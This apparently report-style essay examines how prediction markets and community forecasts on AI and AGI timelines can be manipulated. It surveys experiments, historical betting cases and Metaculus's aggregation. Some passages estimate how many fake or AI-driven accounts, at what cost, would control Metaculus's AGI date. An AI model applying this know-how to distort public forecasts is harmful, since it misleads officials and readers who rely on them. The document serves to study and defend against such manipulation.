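Suspicion alone also hurt managers' decisions. When there were no manipulators but managers thought there might be, prices still pointed to the right answer 95% of the time. A manager whose vote decided the outcome would have earned 374 units on average by always following the highest price. The votes managers actually cast would have earned 237, or 37% less.

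The managers were too suspicious, even given what they knew at the time. Some caution was reasonable because they couldn't know which markets were clean, but following the highest price would have earned an average of 242 units across clean and manipulated markets together, well above the 100 from the safe option.

Managers made worse mistakes when manipulators were present. Their votes were worth less than the status quo, so they would have done better to ignore the market. When everyone knew about the manipulators, 30% of votes went to a policy other than the one with the highest price. Yet when the highest price was at least four times the next highest, it pointed to the true state in 14 of 15 markets where everyone knew about the manipulators and 11 of 13 where people only suspected them.

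The evidence on suspicion alone is less solid than it looks from the percentages. It comes from students in seven sessions of each type, and the fall in votes for the right policy, from 88% to 71%, was not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.065). The rise in votes for the status quo, from 2% to 13%, was significant (p = 0.045). Prices also seemed to fluctuate more when traders were suspicious, which may have discouraged some managers from using them. But the prices were still just as good a guide to the true state, so the managers lost money by not using them.

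A company or campaigner who wants the government to do nothing may therefore only need to cast doubt on a forecast, without moving it. Suppose a market gives a high probability of a dangerous AI capability, and officials are considering a precaution. An opponent can point out, perhaps correctly, that the market is thin and that somebody could have pushed the price. In the experiment, managers kept the status quo in 2% of markets they knew were clean and in 14% of clean markets they suspected of being manipulated. An obvious, failed attempt at manipulation might have a similar effect, since it would give people a reason to distrust the price even after other traders had corrected it.

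Officials who reject a price because they suspect manipulation still need another source for their forecast. Choo and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu in which some participants had incentives to manipulate. Markets combined the participants' information better than group discussions did, but both the participants and outside observers trusted the discussions more.

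## Field experiments and real attempts to move prices

A laboratory market lasts a few minutes and everyone in it is paying attention, whereas days may pass on a real platform before anyone notices a strange price. Researchers have therefore run experiments in real markets, placing bets that reflected no information and watching how other people responded. In the largest of these experiments, more than half of the small price change caused by the bets remained after two months. In two earlier experiments, the effect disappeared within a day.

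### Random pushes on Manifold

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each of 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold to one of three groups with equal probability. They bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by five points in the first group, bought enough "no" shares to lower it by five points in the second, and did nothing in the third. They recorded the prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

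The experiment needed many markets because prices move even without the experimenters' bets. If a market stands at 55% a month after a bet pushed it up from 50%, the push may have lasted, or traders may have undone it and then raised the price again in response to news. With hundreds of markets, news should affect each group about equally, so any remaining gap between the groups comes from the bets.

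Right after the bets, the markets pushed up and the markets pushed down were ten points further apart than before. This added gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week (25% reversion), 6.9 after 30 days (31%) and 5.6 after 60 days (44%). Excluding the 46 markets that had resolved by day 60, whose prices were close to 0 or 100% regardless of the bets, 60-day reversion was 41%. The 60-day figures are rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 8 points, but there is little doubt that part of the effect remained.

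This was much more than Rasooly and Rozzi had expected. In their preregistered plan, they guessed that the gap would be about three points after one week.

Traders undid more of the push in busier markets, as these one-week figures show:

| Characteristic of the market | Reversion with it | Reversion without it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody had traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
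| Metaculus carried the same question | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| More traders than the median | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| More comments than the median | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| More total trading than the median | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the usual 5% level. The difference for Metaculus is based on about 76 markets and is significant only at the 10% level. Rasooly and Rozzi could not randomize how many traders each market had, so the busy markets may have been harder to move for some other reason. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), 63% of the push remained after a week.

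### Why a push can last

Rasooly and Rozzi built a model to explain both the reversion and its limits. Suppose somebody pushes a price from 50% to 55%. Traders with different beliefs then all help bring the price down. One who believes the chance is 70% sells some of her "yes" shares, because they are now a worse bargain. One who believes it is 52% switches from "yes" to "no", and one who believes it is 30% buys more "no" shares.

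The traders stop before the price reaches 50%, because they have limited money and dislike risk. In a simulation, 11 traders had 100 units each and beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The market's reserves held 1,000 shares of each kind. These traders undid only 40% of the push to the price, while 61 traders undid 82%.

A manipulator's effect on the price lasts longer if traders learn from the price. In the model, each trader's belief is a weighted average of the market price and her own opinion. Suppose a trader thinks the event has a 40% chance of happening, and she gives the price a weight of 60%. Her belief is then 46% when the price is 50% and 49% when it is 55%. By raising the price five points, the manipulator has raised her belief by three points without giving her any information about the event. Smart and colleagues called the same behavior herding in their simulation.

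With 11 traders, reversion falls from 40% to 26% if everyone gives the price a weight of 60%, and to 16% at a weight of 80%. At 100%, nobody corrects the price because each trader believes it.

Prices reverted more where Metaculus carried the same question, which fits this account, since traders there had another number to consult. But the experiment did not measure how much anyone learned from prices, and some of the new prices may have lasted simply because hardly anyone was there to change them. When planning their next experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi found that only 104 of the markets they had pushed, fewer than a fifth, had any trades in the previous 24 hours. A reader who consults the price is misled in either case, but more active traders would help much more in a neglected market than in one where everyone takes the price as evidence.

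### The same test with dollars

Manifold users might correct prices more eagerly for money than for mana. From December 2024 to February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 dollar-backed Manifold markets, at an average cost of $15.72. They moved prices by four points instead of five because an early version of their paper was already circulating and they worried that repeated five-point jumps would make traders suspicious. There was no control group, but they pushed every market either up or down, which let them measure the gap between the two groups.

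The gap began at eight points and fell to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, a reversion of 42%. This looks faster than in the main experiment, but these markets were also busier. In mana markets with a trade in the previous 24 hours, reversion was 51% after a week. The samples are too small to tell whether prices revert faster with real money or mana, and there is no sign in them that real money alone makes a price much harder to manipulate.

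### What follows for questions about AI

AI was the most common topic in the main experiment, with 103 of the 817 markets. Rasooly and Rozzi report results only for all topics together, so it is unclear whether the AI markets behaved differently. They also left out every market due to resolve after 2025. They thought that very long-run markets, such as those resolving in 2030, might be "relatively easy to manipulate" but were less typical of other platforms. The experiment therefore did not test the AGI questions that people quote most often.

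Their suspicion is reasonable, because traders gain little by correcting a price in a ten-year market. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus AGI question had 23 traders, slightly fewer than the average of 27 in the experiment. But it had a higher trading volume in mana than most of the markets tested, and traders can compare its price with the Metaculus forecast, which helps only if nobody has manipulated that forecast too.

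A manipulator who wants to influence a vote next week only needs her push to last until then, and a 25% reversion after seven days would leave three quarters of it in place. She could also do better than Rasooly and Rozzi, who placed only one bet per market. They point out that a real manipulator could bet repeatedly, vary the amounts and post comments in support of the new price. They also suspect that very large pushes would fade faster because they look implausible. If so, a shift in an AGI probability from 30% to 35% would last longer than one from 30% to 70%.

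### Bets at the racetrack and in Iowa

In the 1990s the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, compared each horse he bet on with another that had started at similar odds. His bets of $500 and $1,000 visibly moved the odds, but the net effect on other people's betting was close to zero. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, he withdrew the bets after about 12 minutes, and the effect was gone within about 20 minutes.

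Camerer first concluded, in the working paper (Camerer 1996), that bettors had not mistaken his bets for information. Two years later he thought that some had and others had not, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. Either explanation is compatible with an average effect near zero.

The racetrack and Manifold results conflict less than they seem to. At these tracks, the odds depend on how much money is on each horse, so cancelling a bet removes its direct effect. If nobody else had reacted, Camerer would have measured no lasting effect. Rasooly and Rozzi kept their shares, so if nobody else had reacted, the full price change would have lasted. Camerer's experiment shows that bettors did not, on balance, follow a false signal after it was removed, but it can't show how long they would have left the signal uncorrected if it had remained.

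A closer comparison is the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money market run by the University of Iowa. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, describe 11 rounds of trades that one of them made there before the 2000 US presidential election. He chose which party to back using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and it was hard to check whether news had broken. His trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of the market's volume.

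The prices he pushed rose by about 4% in the first half-hour, which would take a 50-cent share to 52 cents. Half of the increase disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve.

Iowa ran two markets on the election, one on which candidate would win the most votes and one on vote shares. When the researcher traded to move prices in only one market, prices in the other barely changed. Traders who thought he had inside information should have adjusted both, so they apparently didn't learn much from his trades. When he moved prices in both at once, as an insider probably would, the effect lasted about a day. This result comes from only a few rounds and the estimates are imprecise, but it suggests that manipulation is more convincing when it is consistent across related markets.

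Iowa's traders had advantages that Manifold's often lacked. About a thousand of them were following one presidential race, with frequent polls to check prices against and an election at most 110 days away. Nobody could stake more than $500, so no single trader could dominate. Sample size also explains some of the difference in results. Rasooly and Rozzi had hundreds of separate markets, while the Iowa experiment had 11 rounds of trades in one election, which would have made a small lasting effect hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

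An AGI market has few traders, no polls and no election day, so in most of these respects it is more like a quiet Manifold market than the Iowa market in 2000.

### Accusations in old New York

New York once had a large and fairly open market in election bets. In 1916 people bet $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the election campaigns spent. Party officials bet publicly, and newspapers regularly accused them of betting to make their candidates look stronger.

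Rhode and Strumpf collected election betting odds from 1880 to 1944 and found 46 accusations of manipulation. In 19 of them, newspapers alleged that somebody had bet to distort the odds. The others concerned sham bets between friends, or offers that the bettor withdrew as soon as somebody accepted. In presidential races, odds fell by about two points around an alleged Republican manipulation and recovered the next day. They rose by about 12 points around an alleged Democratic one, then fell sharply within two days. When the researchers included races for governor and mayor, odds were still somewhat high five days after an alleged Democratic manipulation.

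These figures can't show that other bettors defeated the manipulators. Newspapers probably alleged manipulation just after the odds had jumped, and prices often fall back after an unusual jump, whatever caused it. Some of the jumps may also have been honest reactions to news. Rhode and Strumpf concluded in an earlier article, *Historical presidential betting markets* (2004), that the markets forecast elections remarkably well despite active attempts to manipulate them. This is good evidence that manipulation did not ruin the market over 70 years, but only weak evidence about whether the odds were accurate on any given day.

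On 15 October 2004, the price of shares in George W. Bush's re-election on the site TradeSports fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. The company confirmed that one investor's trades caused the drop. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. A month earlier, the price had dropped 13 points in 14 minutes, and the effect took about 45 minutes to disappear.

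Neither case has a control group, but the speed of the recovery partly makes up for that. Real news that lowered a president's price by 44 points would not usually stop mattering within minutes, so other traders almost certainly decided that the seller was wrong. The records don't show the seller's motive, though some commentators believed he was trying to help Bush's opponent, John Kerry.

If he wanted publicity, he got it cheaply. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that the October trades cost about $20,000 and note that a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal*, one of the papers that covered the episode, would have cost $200,000. Newspaper reports can also preserve a wrong price permanently, even if the market corrects it within five minutes.

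### Berlin in 1999 and Romney in 2012

Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel's *Manipulation in political stock markets* (2004) reports evidence of manipulation in two markets on Berlin's 1999 state election. Rasooly and Rozzi count it among the studies that show people trying to manipulate markets, but argue that such studies can't easily show how well the attempts worked, because nobody knows what the prices would have been without them.

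For the 2012 US presidential election, researchers had a partial substitute for a control group. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) uses a record of every trade in the election market on Intrade, an Irish exchange. One anonymous trader lost $6.9 million after making more than a third of all bets on Mitt Romney to win and a fifth of all bets on Barack Obama to lose.

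Much of this money kept prices from moving. The trader placed very large standing orders to buy Romney shares and sell Obama shares. When bad news led others to sell Romney shares, these orders absorbed the sales, and the price could not fall until the orders ran out. Rothschild and Sethi call this a firewall. For several hours on election day, Intrade's prices hardly moved while prices on the rival exchange Betfair moved sharply. The trader withdrew the orders just as polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state to finish voting, and Intrade's prices immediately jumped to match Betfair's.

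Anyone looking only at Intrade's chart would have seen a calm market. The comparison with Betfair is strong evidence that the orders distorted Intrade's price, though the two exchanges had different customers, so their prices could have differed a little anyway.

The comparison doesn't show why the trader did it. Betting in only one direction is not suspicious, since 87% of Intrade's traders never switched sides, and many supporters of a candidate sincerely overestimate his chances. A rich trader who believed Romney would win might also place large standing orders to buy many shares without driving up the price, and might cancel them once the results looked bad. Rothschild and Sethi find manipulation more plausible. They see little sign that the trader could have profited through the stock market, and suggest that the trader hoped to sustain donations, morale and turnout. Their explanation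 is an inference, but the timing fits it, because a misleading price could no longer influence swing-state voters once the polls there had closed.

### Conviction or manipulation on Polymarket

In October 2024 four Polymarket accounts held more than 41 million shares in a Donald Trump victory, worth nearly $26 million. Lake (2024) reports in *A handful of pro-Trump bettors have dumped more than $25 million* that Trump's chance of winning on the market rose from about even at the start of the month to 60% on 18 October. Polls still showed a very close race.

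The purchases were probably large enough to move the price. Net buying of $26 million from a starting price of 50% would have accompanied a rise of 6 to 24 points, according to Tsang and Yang's price-impact estimates for that autumn. The actual rise was about 10 points. But these estimates describe how buying and prices moved together, so they can't show how much of the rise the four accounts caused.

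The political strategist Tom Bonier told Lake he believed there was a coordinated effort to change how people saw the race. He pointed out that the accounts had bought far fewer shares in the market on the national popular vote, where Kamala Harris was the favourite. Someone seeking headlines would have had little reason to spend money there.

Somebody who believed Trump would win might have done the same. A candidate can win the presidency while losing the popular vote, so a bettor could be confident about one and unsure about the other. Trump won, and every share still in the accounts paid a dollar. This doesn't prove that the buyers were sincere, since a manipulator can back the winner by luck. Nor does the Intrade trader's loss prove that he or she was insincere.

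The size of a trade is therefore poor evidence of manipulation. Better clues are whether the buyer accepted worse prices than necessary, timed purchases for publicity or ignored cheaper shares elsewhere. These still don't prove manipulation, and false accusations do harm too, as the laboratory experiments on suspicion showed. Investigators can establish a motive more easily when traders profit from the trades themselves. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, study traders who profit by moving prices around the time very short contracts settle.

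Influential people helped to publicize the price, whoever moved it. Elon Musk told his followers that the markets were "more accurate than polls, as actual money is on the line".

### Fake polls and a nine-second jump

Someone can also try to move a price by giving traders false information to trade on. In the summer of 2026 a 21-year-old invented a polling company, Median Strategies, and published made-up polls on the Los Angeles mayor's race and on elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. News organisations reported the figures as real, and the mayor, Karen Bass, shared a poll that put her ahead.

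The evidence so far suggests that he wasn't trying to profit on prediction markets, though many people assumed he was. According to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, sources familiar with his Kalshi account said he had not bet on the races involved, and a Polymarket employee said he did not seem to have an account there. Polymarket's overseas platform allows anonymous trading, so the employee's statement is weaker evidence than the Kalshi sources' account. He called the polls a short-term social experiment.

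Kalshi said that its markets "barely reacted" to the fake polls, and presented this as proof that the markets filter out misinformation. Traders may have recognized the polls as fake, ignored them because they added no new information, or reacted to them while other news pushed prices the other way. To separate these explanations, someone would have to release false polls at random, which would be indefensible in a real election.

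Markets may not reliably filter polls. Before Wisconsin's primary for governor, polls showed the Democrat David Crowley far behind and Kalshi's traders gave him little chance, but he won. One upset proves little, since long shots sometimes win even when the odds are right. But if traders mostly follow polls, a more convincing fake poll could move them, and its author would only have to make it up. For an AI question, the equivalent might be a forged test result or a false rumour about a model's release.

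Kalshi also said that a trader bet more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt, the Republican candidate in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, and that this moved the odds for only nine seconds.

If this is right, other traders had a lot of money ready and saw no reason to think the buyer knew something they didn't. The opposite happened in a typical Manifold market. But the reported claim leaves out how far the price moved, how close it came to its old level, and what offers were in the market beforehand. Kalshi chose the example and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. One case also can't show how often such pushes fail, and nobody has established that the trader was trying to mislead anyone.

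Even taken at face value, the episode provides little evidence about thin markets, such as the many congressional ones where the Anti-Corruption Data Collective estimates that $100 could move the price. The million-dollar attempt in Los Angeles failed because other people immediately bet against it, and few AGI markets have nearly that much money available to counter a manipulator.

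## Moving a community forecast or an expert panel

Pushing a market price away from the truth costs a trader money, but a Metaculus user who enters a date she doesn't believe risks only points, and nobody earns money by correcting her. A community forecast's main protections are the number of other forecasters and the formula that combines their answers.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each user and numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest (N). Forecast number n gets a weight of e^√n, where e is about 2.718. On a yes-or-no question, the site publishes the weighted median, the probability with equal weight on either side. On a question about timing, it combines users' probability distributions into one weighted distribution, and the date people quote is the median of that distribution.

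Recent forecasts count far more than old ones. With 100 forecasts, the newest has about 5% of the total weight and the oldest has almost none. According to the site's FAQ, roughly √N people must forecast or update to change the result substantially. That is about 10 people on a question with 100 forecasters, and about 44 on the AGI question, which has about 1,900.

A user's track record does not affect her weight in the community forecast. An account that was opened today and has just made its first forecast counts slightly more than a forecaster with years of good results who last updated yesterday. Metaculus used to calculate a second aggregate that gave more weight to users with better records, and this would probably have given little influence to an account with no history. Metaculus retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107 and the community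 forecast's was 0.108, so the weighting had added little accuracy.

The site hides the community forecast for a while after a question opens, so that the first few answers don't influence later ones. The AGI question opened in 2020, so that period has ended and visitors see the community's forecast date before they enter their own.

### Medians, means and pooled odds

Suppose a site takes a simple median, with no recency weights. N honest forecasters have entered dates for AGI, and k manipulators then enter dates earlier than any of these. Half of all the forecasts, (N + k)/2, must fall before the new median. The manipulators supply k of those, which leaves (N − k)/2 honest ones. The median therefore moves from the middle of the honest forecasts to the quantile

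(1 − k/N)/2.

If 20 manipulators join 100 honest forecasters and all submit early dates, the median moves to the 40th percentile of the honest dates. That is a small shift when the honest forecasters mostly agree, but it can be years when their dates are decades apart, as they are for AGI. The manipulators can choose believable dates, because any date earlier than the new median has the same effect.

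A site could also publish the mean or the pooled odds. To pool odds, it converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes their geometric mean and converts the result back to a probability. The table shows what five false reports do to each aggregate when 100 honest forecasters all give the same answer:

| Honest reports | False reports | Median | Mean | Pooled odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 10% | None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
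| 100 at 10% | 5 at 99.9% | 10% | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| 100 at 10% | 5 at 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| 100 at 1% | 5 at 99.9% | 1% | 5.7% | 1.7% |

When the honest probability is low, as it often is for catastrophes, the mean is easy to raise but hard to lower, because a forecast such as 10% is already close to zero. Pooled odds are less sensitive in the last row, but unless the site caps forecasts, there is no limit to how far extreme ones can move them. If the site accepted forecasts of 99.9999%, five of them would raise the pooled odds in the second row from 10% to 19.2%, while the mean would stay at 14.3%.

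In this example, the median stays at 10% despite a minority of false reports only because all the honest forecasters agree. Even then, it jumps to 99.9% once the false reports outnumber the honest ones.

### Why late accounts count for more

Without recency weights, an attacker would need 101 false accounts to reach that breaking point against 100 honest forecasters. With Metaculus's weights, 13 are enough if they forecast last. Twenty false accounts would hold 65% of the weight if they forecast last, but only about 0.06% if they forecast first.

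The effect is even more striking on the AGI question. In October 2026 Metaculus showed a median of November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028. The table estimates what would have happened if new accounts had then put nearly all their probability on very early dates:

| New accounts | Share of all forecasters | Share of weight | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 1.2% | About three weeks earlier |
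| 20 | 1.0% | 21% | About June 2029 |
| 44 | 2.3% | 40% | Before late March 2028 |
| 60 | 3.1% | Just over 50% | Any date the group chooses |

These rough figures assume that all 1,900 forecasts still stood, that the site removed none of the new accounts, and that the probability in the honest forecasts was spread evenly between the published median and quartiles. With a simple median of the combined distribution, 20 accounts would have moved the date by about 20 days instead of nearly 17 months.

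The median date is easier to push later than earlier because honest forecasters spread their probability more thinly over the years after 2030. On the same assumptions, 20 accounts could have moved the median to about the end of 2033. A company that wanted AGI to seem distant would therefore have needed fewer accounts than a campaigner who wanted to move the date the same number of years earlier.

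Later honest forecasts gradually undo the manipulation. Sixty new ones would halve the weight of the 20 accounts. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,499 forecasters in early 2025 and has gained roughly 20 a month since then. If only newcomers forecast, halving the weight would take about three months, but updates from existing users would shorten that. The manipulators could restore their weight by resubmitting the same forecasts, which Metaculus calls "reaffirming".

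Recency weighting has a good purpose. A simple median would be much harder to manipulate but would include years of outdated opinion.

Questions with fewer forecasters are easier to manipulate. As of October 2026, 168 people had forecast whether humans would be extinct five years after AGI, and the community forecast was 1%. Eighteen new accounts could have outweighed all of them. Only 14 people had forecast the death rate from infectious disease five years after AGI, and five new accounts could have outweighed them.

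Data from resolved questions also show that one person can affect a community forecast. In *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus*, Bosse, who worked for Metaculus, recalculated the site's community forecasts, leaving out one user at a time. More than 90% of contributions changed the forecast's Brier score by no more than 2%. But even on questions with over 100 forecasters, one person could improve or worsen the score by 5 to 10%. Bosse measured accuracy, not how far the forecast moved, and had no reason to think that these users were manipulators.

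### False accounts in practice

Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who opens puppet accounts and uses them to make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered, so that her own score looks better by comparison. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. The forecaster wants points and may not care what readers believe, but her bad forecasts still distort the published forecast.

Cash competitions have some protection against this. The rules of Metaculus (2025) say that anyone who enters a competition more than once forfeits all their entries, and that winners may have to prove their identity. Metaculus also banned bots and multiple accounts from a policy tournament with the research organisation RAND. But someone manipulating the forecast AGI date has no prize to collect, so they never face the identity check for winners.

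There is little public evidence that anyone has used extra accounts to shift a forecast on an AI question. Sempere and Lawsen's forecaster is hypothetical. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can't tell which accounts belong to the same person, and ordinary changes of opinion could hide a small manipulation. Between late October and early December 2026, the forecast date for AGI moved about seven months earlier. By the same rough arithmetic, nine new accounts could have caused that shift, though AI news is a much more likely explanation.

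### Influence without false accounts

A manipulator can move a community forecast by recruiting real people instead of creating fake accounts. Suppose a campaigner asks 20 followers who sincerely expect AGI by 2028 to enter their forecasts on Metaculus. The published date moves about as far as it would with 20 fake accounts, even though each person gives an honest forecast from a single account. This is manipulation if the campaigner did it to influence readers. If the same 20 people had joined because they enjoyed a podcast about AI, the forecast would be just as unrepresentative, but nobody would have manipulated it.

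Scoring rules also affect who takes part. Some sites have ranked users by average Brier score. Sempere and Lawsen prove that, under this ranking, a forecaster with an average of p(1 − p) should skip any question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if she knows that probability exactly. With an average of 0.16, for example, she should answer only when the chance is below 20% or above 80%. The best forecasters therefore have a reason to leave the most uncertain questions to others.

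Other scoring rules reward people for copying. Suppose two users forecast 20% and 60%, and a third, who knows nothing about the question, enters their average of 40%. If the event happens, the first two get Brier penalties of 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, and the third gets 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the first two average 0.20 and the third gets 0.16. The third user beats their average either way, so a site that scores people against other users' average score rewards her even though she added no information.

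Copying the community forecast makes it slower to respond to news. Bosse found that entering a prediction identical to the current community forecast could change that forecast's eventual score by more than 10%, and thought this was because such entries hold the median in place.

A false number can also persist after the site has removed the accounts that created it. Suppose 100 people have forecast 10%, and false accounts raise the published figure to 30%. Twenty honest people then visit the question on the same day. Each believes the answer is 10% but also trusts the crowd, so they enter 20%, halfway between the two. The site then deletes the false accounts. Because newer forecasts count for more, the 20 latest ones now hold 65% of the weight, and the community forecast stays at 20% until enough people update.

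A comment that persuades 20 active forecasters moves the forecast as much as 20 accounts would. Metaculus makes new users wait 12 hours before they can comment, to limit spam, but it also promotes persuasive writing. Each week it features six top comments in an email, and 40% of a comment's ranking score comes from votes by readers who say it changed their mind. This is a sensible way to reward useful arguments, and other users can point out errors, but it also offers a large audience to someone who argues well for a date she doesn't believe.

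On the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, users can see each other's probabilities. Sempere and Lawsen note that if someone with a strong record enters 100% without a comment, others may infer that she has private information. A respected forecaster with an outside interest could mislead people this way without writing anything false.

The closest documented cases of deception come from election betting. In July 2017 an obscure firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The next day, PredictIt shares in Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then finished at 70. The firm denied wanting to move the market, and a political scientist who looked into the case thought the main motive was probably to mock the press. Sempere and Lawsen wrote in 2021 that false information was not yet an urgent problem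 on forecasting sites, perhaps because the sites were too small to be worth targeting. That protection has weakened as AI forecasts have become more prominent.

### How recruitment decides a panel's answer

The organisers of an expert panel choose its members, so outsiders can't flood it with new accounts, but the organisers have the same power over the median that a manipulator has on an open site. If they add 20 people who forecast very early dates to a panel of 100, the median moves to the 40th percentile of the original answers, even if every member answers sincerely.

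Forecasts can differ greatly between groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. After months of exchanging arguments, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

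If everyone on a new panel gave the median answer of their own group, a panel of 49 AI experts and 51 superforecasters would have a median forecast for extinction of 0.38%. Replacing two of the superforecasters with experts would raise it to 3%. The two groups' real answers overlap, so the change would be more gradual, but an organiser could still get a reassuring or an alarming headline by choosing whom to invite.

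In more recent panels, no group always gives the higher or the earlier answer. On LEAP's question about ForecastBench, superforecasters gave the earliest median date and the public the latest. LEAP surveys far more members of the public than experts or superforecasters, so a single median of all respondents would mostly reflect the public's answers. The institute avoids this by reporting the groups separately, but a journalist who wants one number still has to pick a group.

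No mix of forecasters is a neutral standard. Superforecasters have the best general forecasting records and seldom work for AI companies, but Todd found that they had underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts had. The experts know more about the technology, but more of them have a stake in it. An organiser who invites more experts may be trying to improve the forecast, to make AI seem more important, or both, and the published median would be the same in each case.

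### AI forecasters

AI forecasting programs have improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that a team of the site's professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of the four gaps could have been due to chance. By May 2026, individual AI models were close to the accuracy of the community forecast. A bot from the startup Preseen came third among more than 1,100 entrants in that spring's Metaculus Cup.

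*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an Astral Codex Ten post from mid-2026, concluded that the best bots and the best people were too close to say which forecast better. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity on ForecastBench, about four months earlier than it had projected from a previous trend line. By late 2026, the best programs were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, and the post notes that AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have, so skill on ordinary questions may not carry over.

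These programs make false accounts much more convincing. Twenty blank profiles that all enter the same date look suspicious. With an AI forecaster, a manipulator could give each account its own interests, explanations and history of sensible forecasts, and mislead only on the question she cares about. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that the most successful bot builders in one tournament spent about $1.40 per question, and the less successful half of the winners about $0.50. At the lower price, 60 accounts could each make 30 forecasts for a total of $900. That many accounts would have been enough in October 2026 to control the forecast date for AGI.

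Metaculus leaves bots out of the community forecast by default, but it can exclude only the accounts it knows are bots. Its competition rules let people use AI tools as long as the final forecast reflects their own decision. An account whose owner pastes in an AI tool's answers may look just like the account of a careful volunteer who used the same tool for research.

AI forecasters could also make manipulation easier to notice. The Astral Codex Ten post describes an $8 forecast, by one company's program, of whether respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The program gave a probability of 7% in five minutes. A second company's program gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. A site or newspaper could run several programs on the AGI question every day and investigate if a gap opened between their forecasts and the community's without obvious news. At $1.40 a run,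 one program would cost about $511 a year.

For this to work, the programs must not rely on the forecast they are meant to check. A program that searches the web for AGI forecasts will probably find the Metaculus date and may move towards it. Independence may also make the programs more accurate. In one Metaculus test, a bot scored 2.76 points per question in live use with a prompt designed to bring its answers closer to the community forecast, compared with 4.71 with the original prompt.

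Agreement between programs is weaker evidence than agreement between people working separately, because many programs use the same few AI models and read the same websites. The two programs from the respiratory question also gave similar answers, 1% and 2.2%, on whether the US and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. The post's author, whose movement was working for such a treaty, admitted he did not accept the result. If people who admire these programs disregard unwelcome answers, a manipulated community forecast could keep its influence even after a program contradicted it.

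In prediction markets, trading programs can make money by correcting prices. One founder told the author that his program had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He said it had already made most of the easy profits, and that rivals' programs were competing for the rest. Programs like these can check hundreds of markets a week, including small ones that people neglect, so they may reverse manipulation faster than Manifold's users did in 2024. But their owners have little to gain from correcting an AGI market where only a few hundred dollars are at stake, and the programs can't correct Metaculus's community forecast, which excludes bots' predictions.

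## Question wording, resolution and insiders at AI companies

Someone who wants readers to believe in an early or late AGI date can cite a published forecast that suits them, without having to move one. Forecasting sites and markets already publish several dates and odds, each for a different definition of AGI, and headlines rarely include the definition. People can also interfere later, by influencing how a question is resolved or by changing the event itself.

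### Three definitions of AGI

Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which British officials cited in 2023, is the easier of Metaculus's two main AGI questions. To qualify, a system must pass tests of conversation, ambiguous sentences, SAT maths and *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the SAT pass mark is 600, and a single system, rather than four separate programs joined together, must pass every test without an excessive amount of training data.

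Under the stronger question, a system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it. Metaculus lets the judges send it text, images and audio. According to Longterm Wiki, the system must also show robotic skills and score highly on two benchmarks: MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and APPS, a set of programming problems. For the robotics test, it has to assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

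Kalshi's contract pays out if OpenAI announces by a given date that it has achieved AGI. The rules, as they appear in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, contain no definition of AGI and no test for it, only the phrase "Outcome verified from OpenAI".

| Question | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker | One system passes four tests of language, maths and game-playing | Median September 2027, with the middle half from September 2026 to November 2029 (October 2026) |
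| Metaculus, stronger | One system passes a harder conversation test, two benchmarks and a robotics test | Median November 2030 (October 2026), then April 2030 (December 2026) |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 (about April 2026) |

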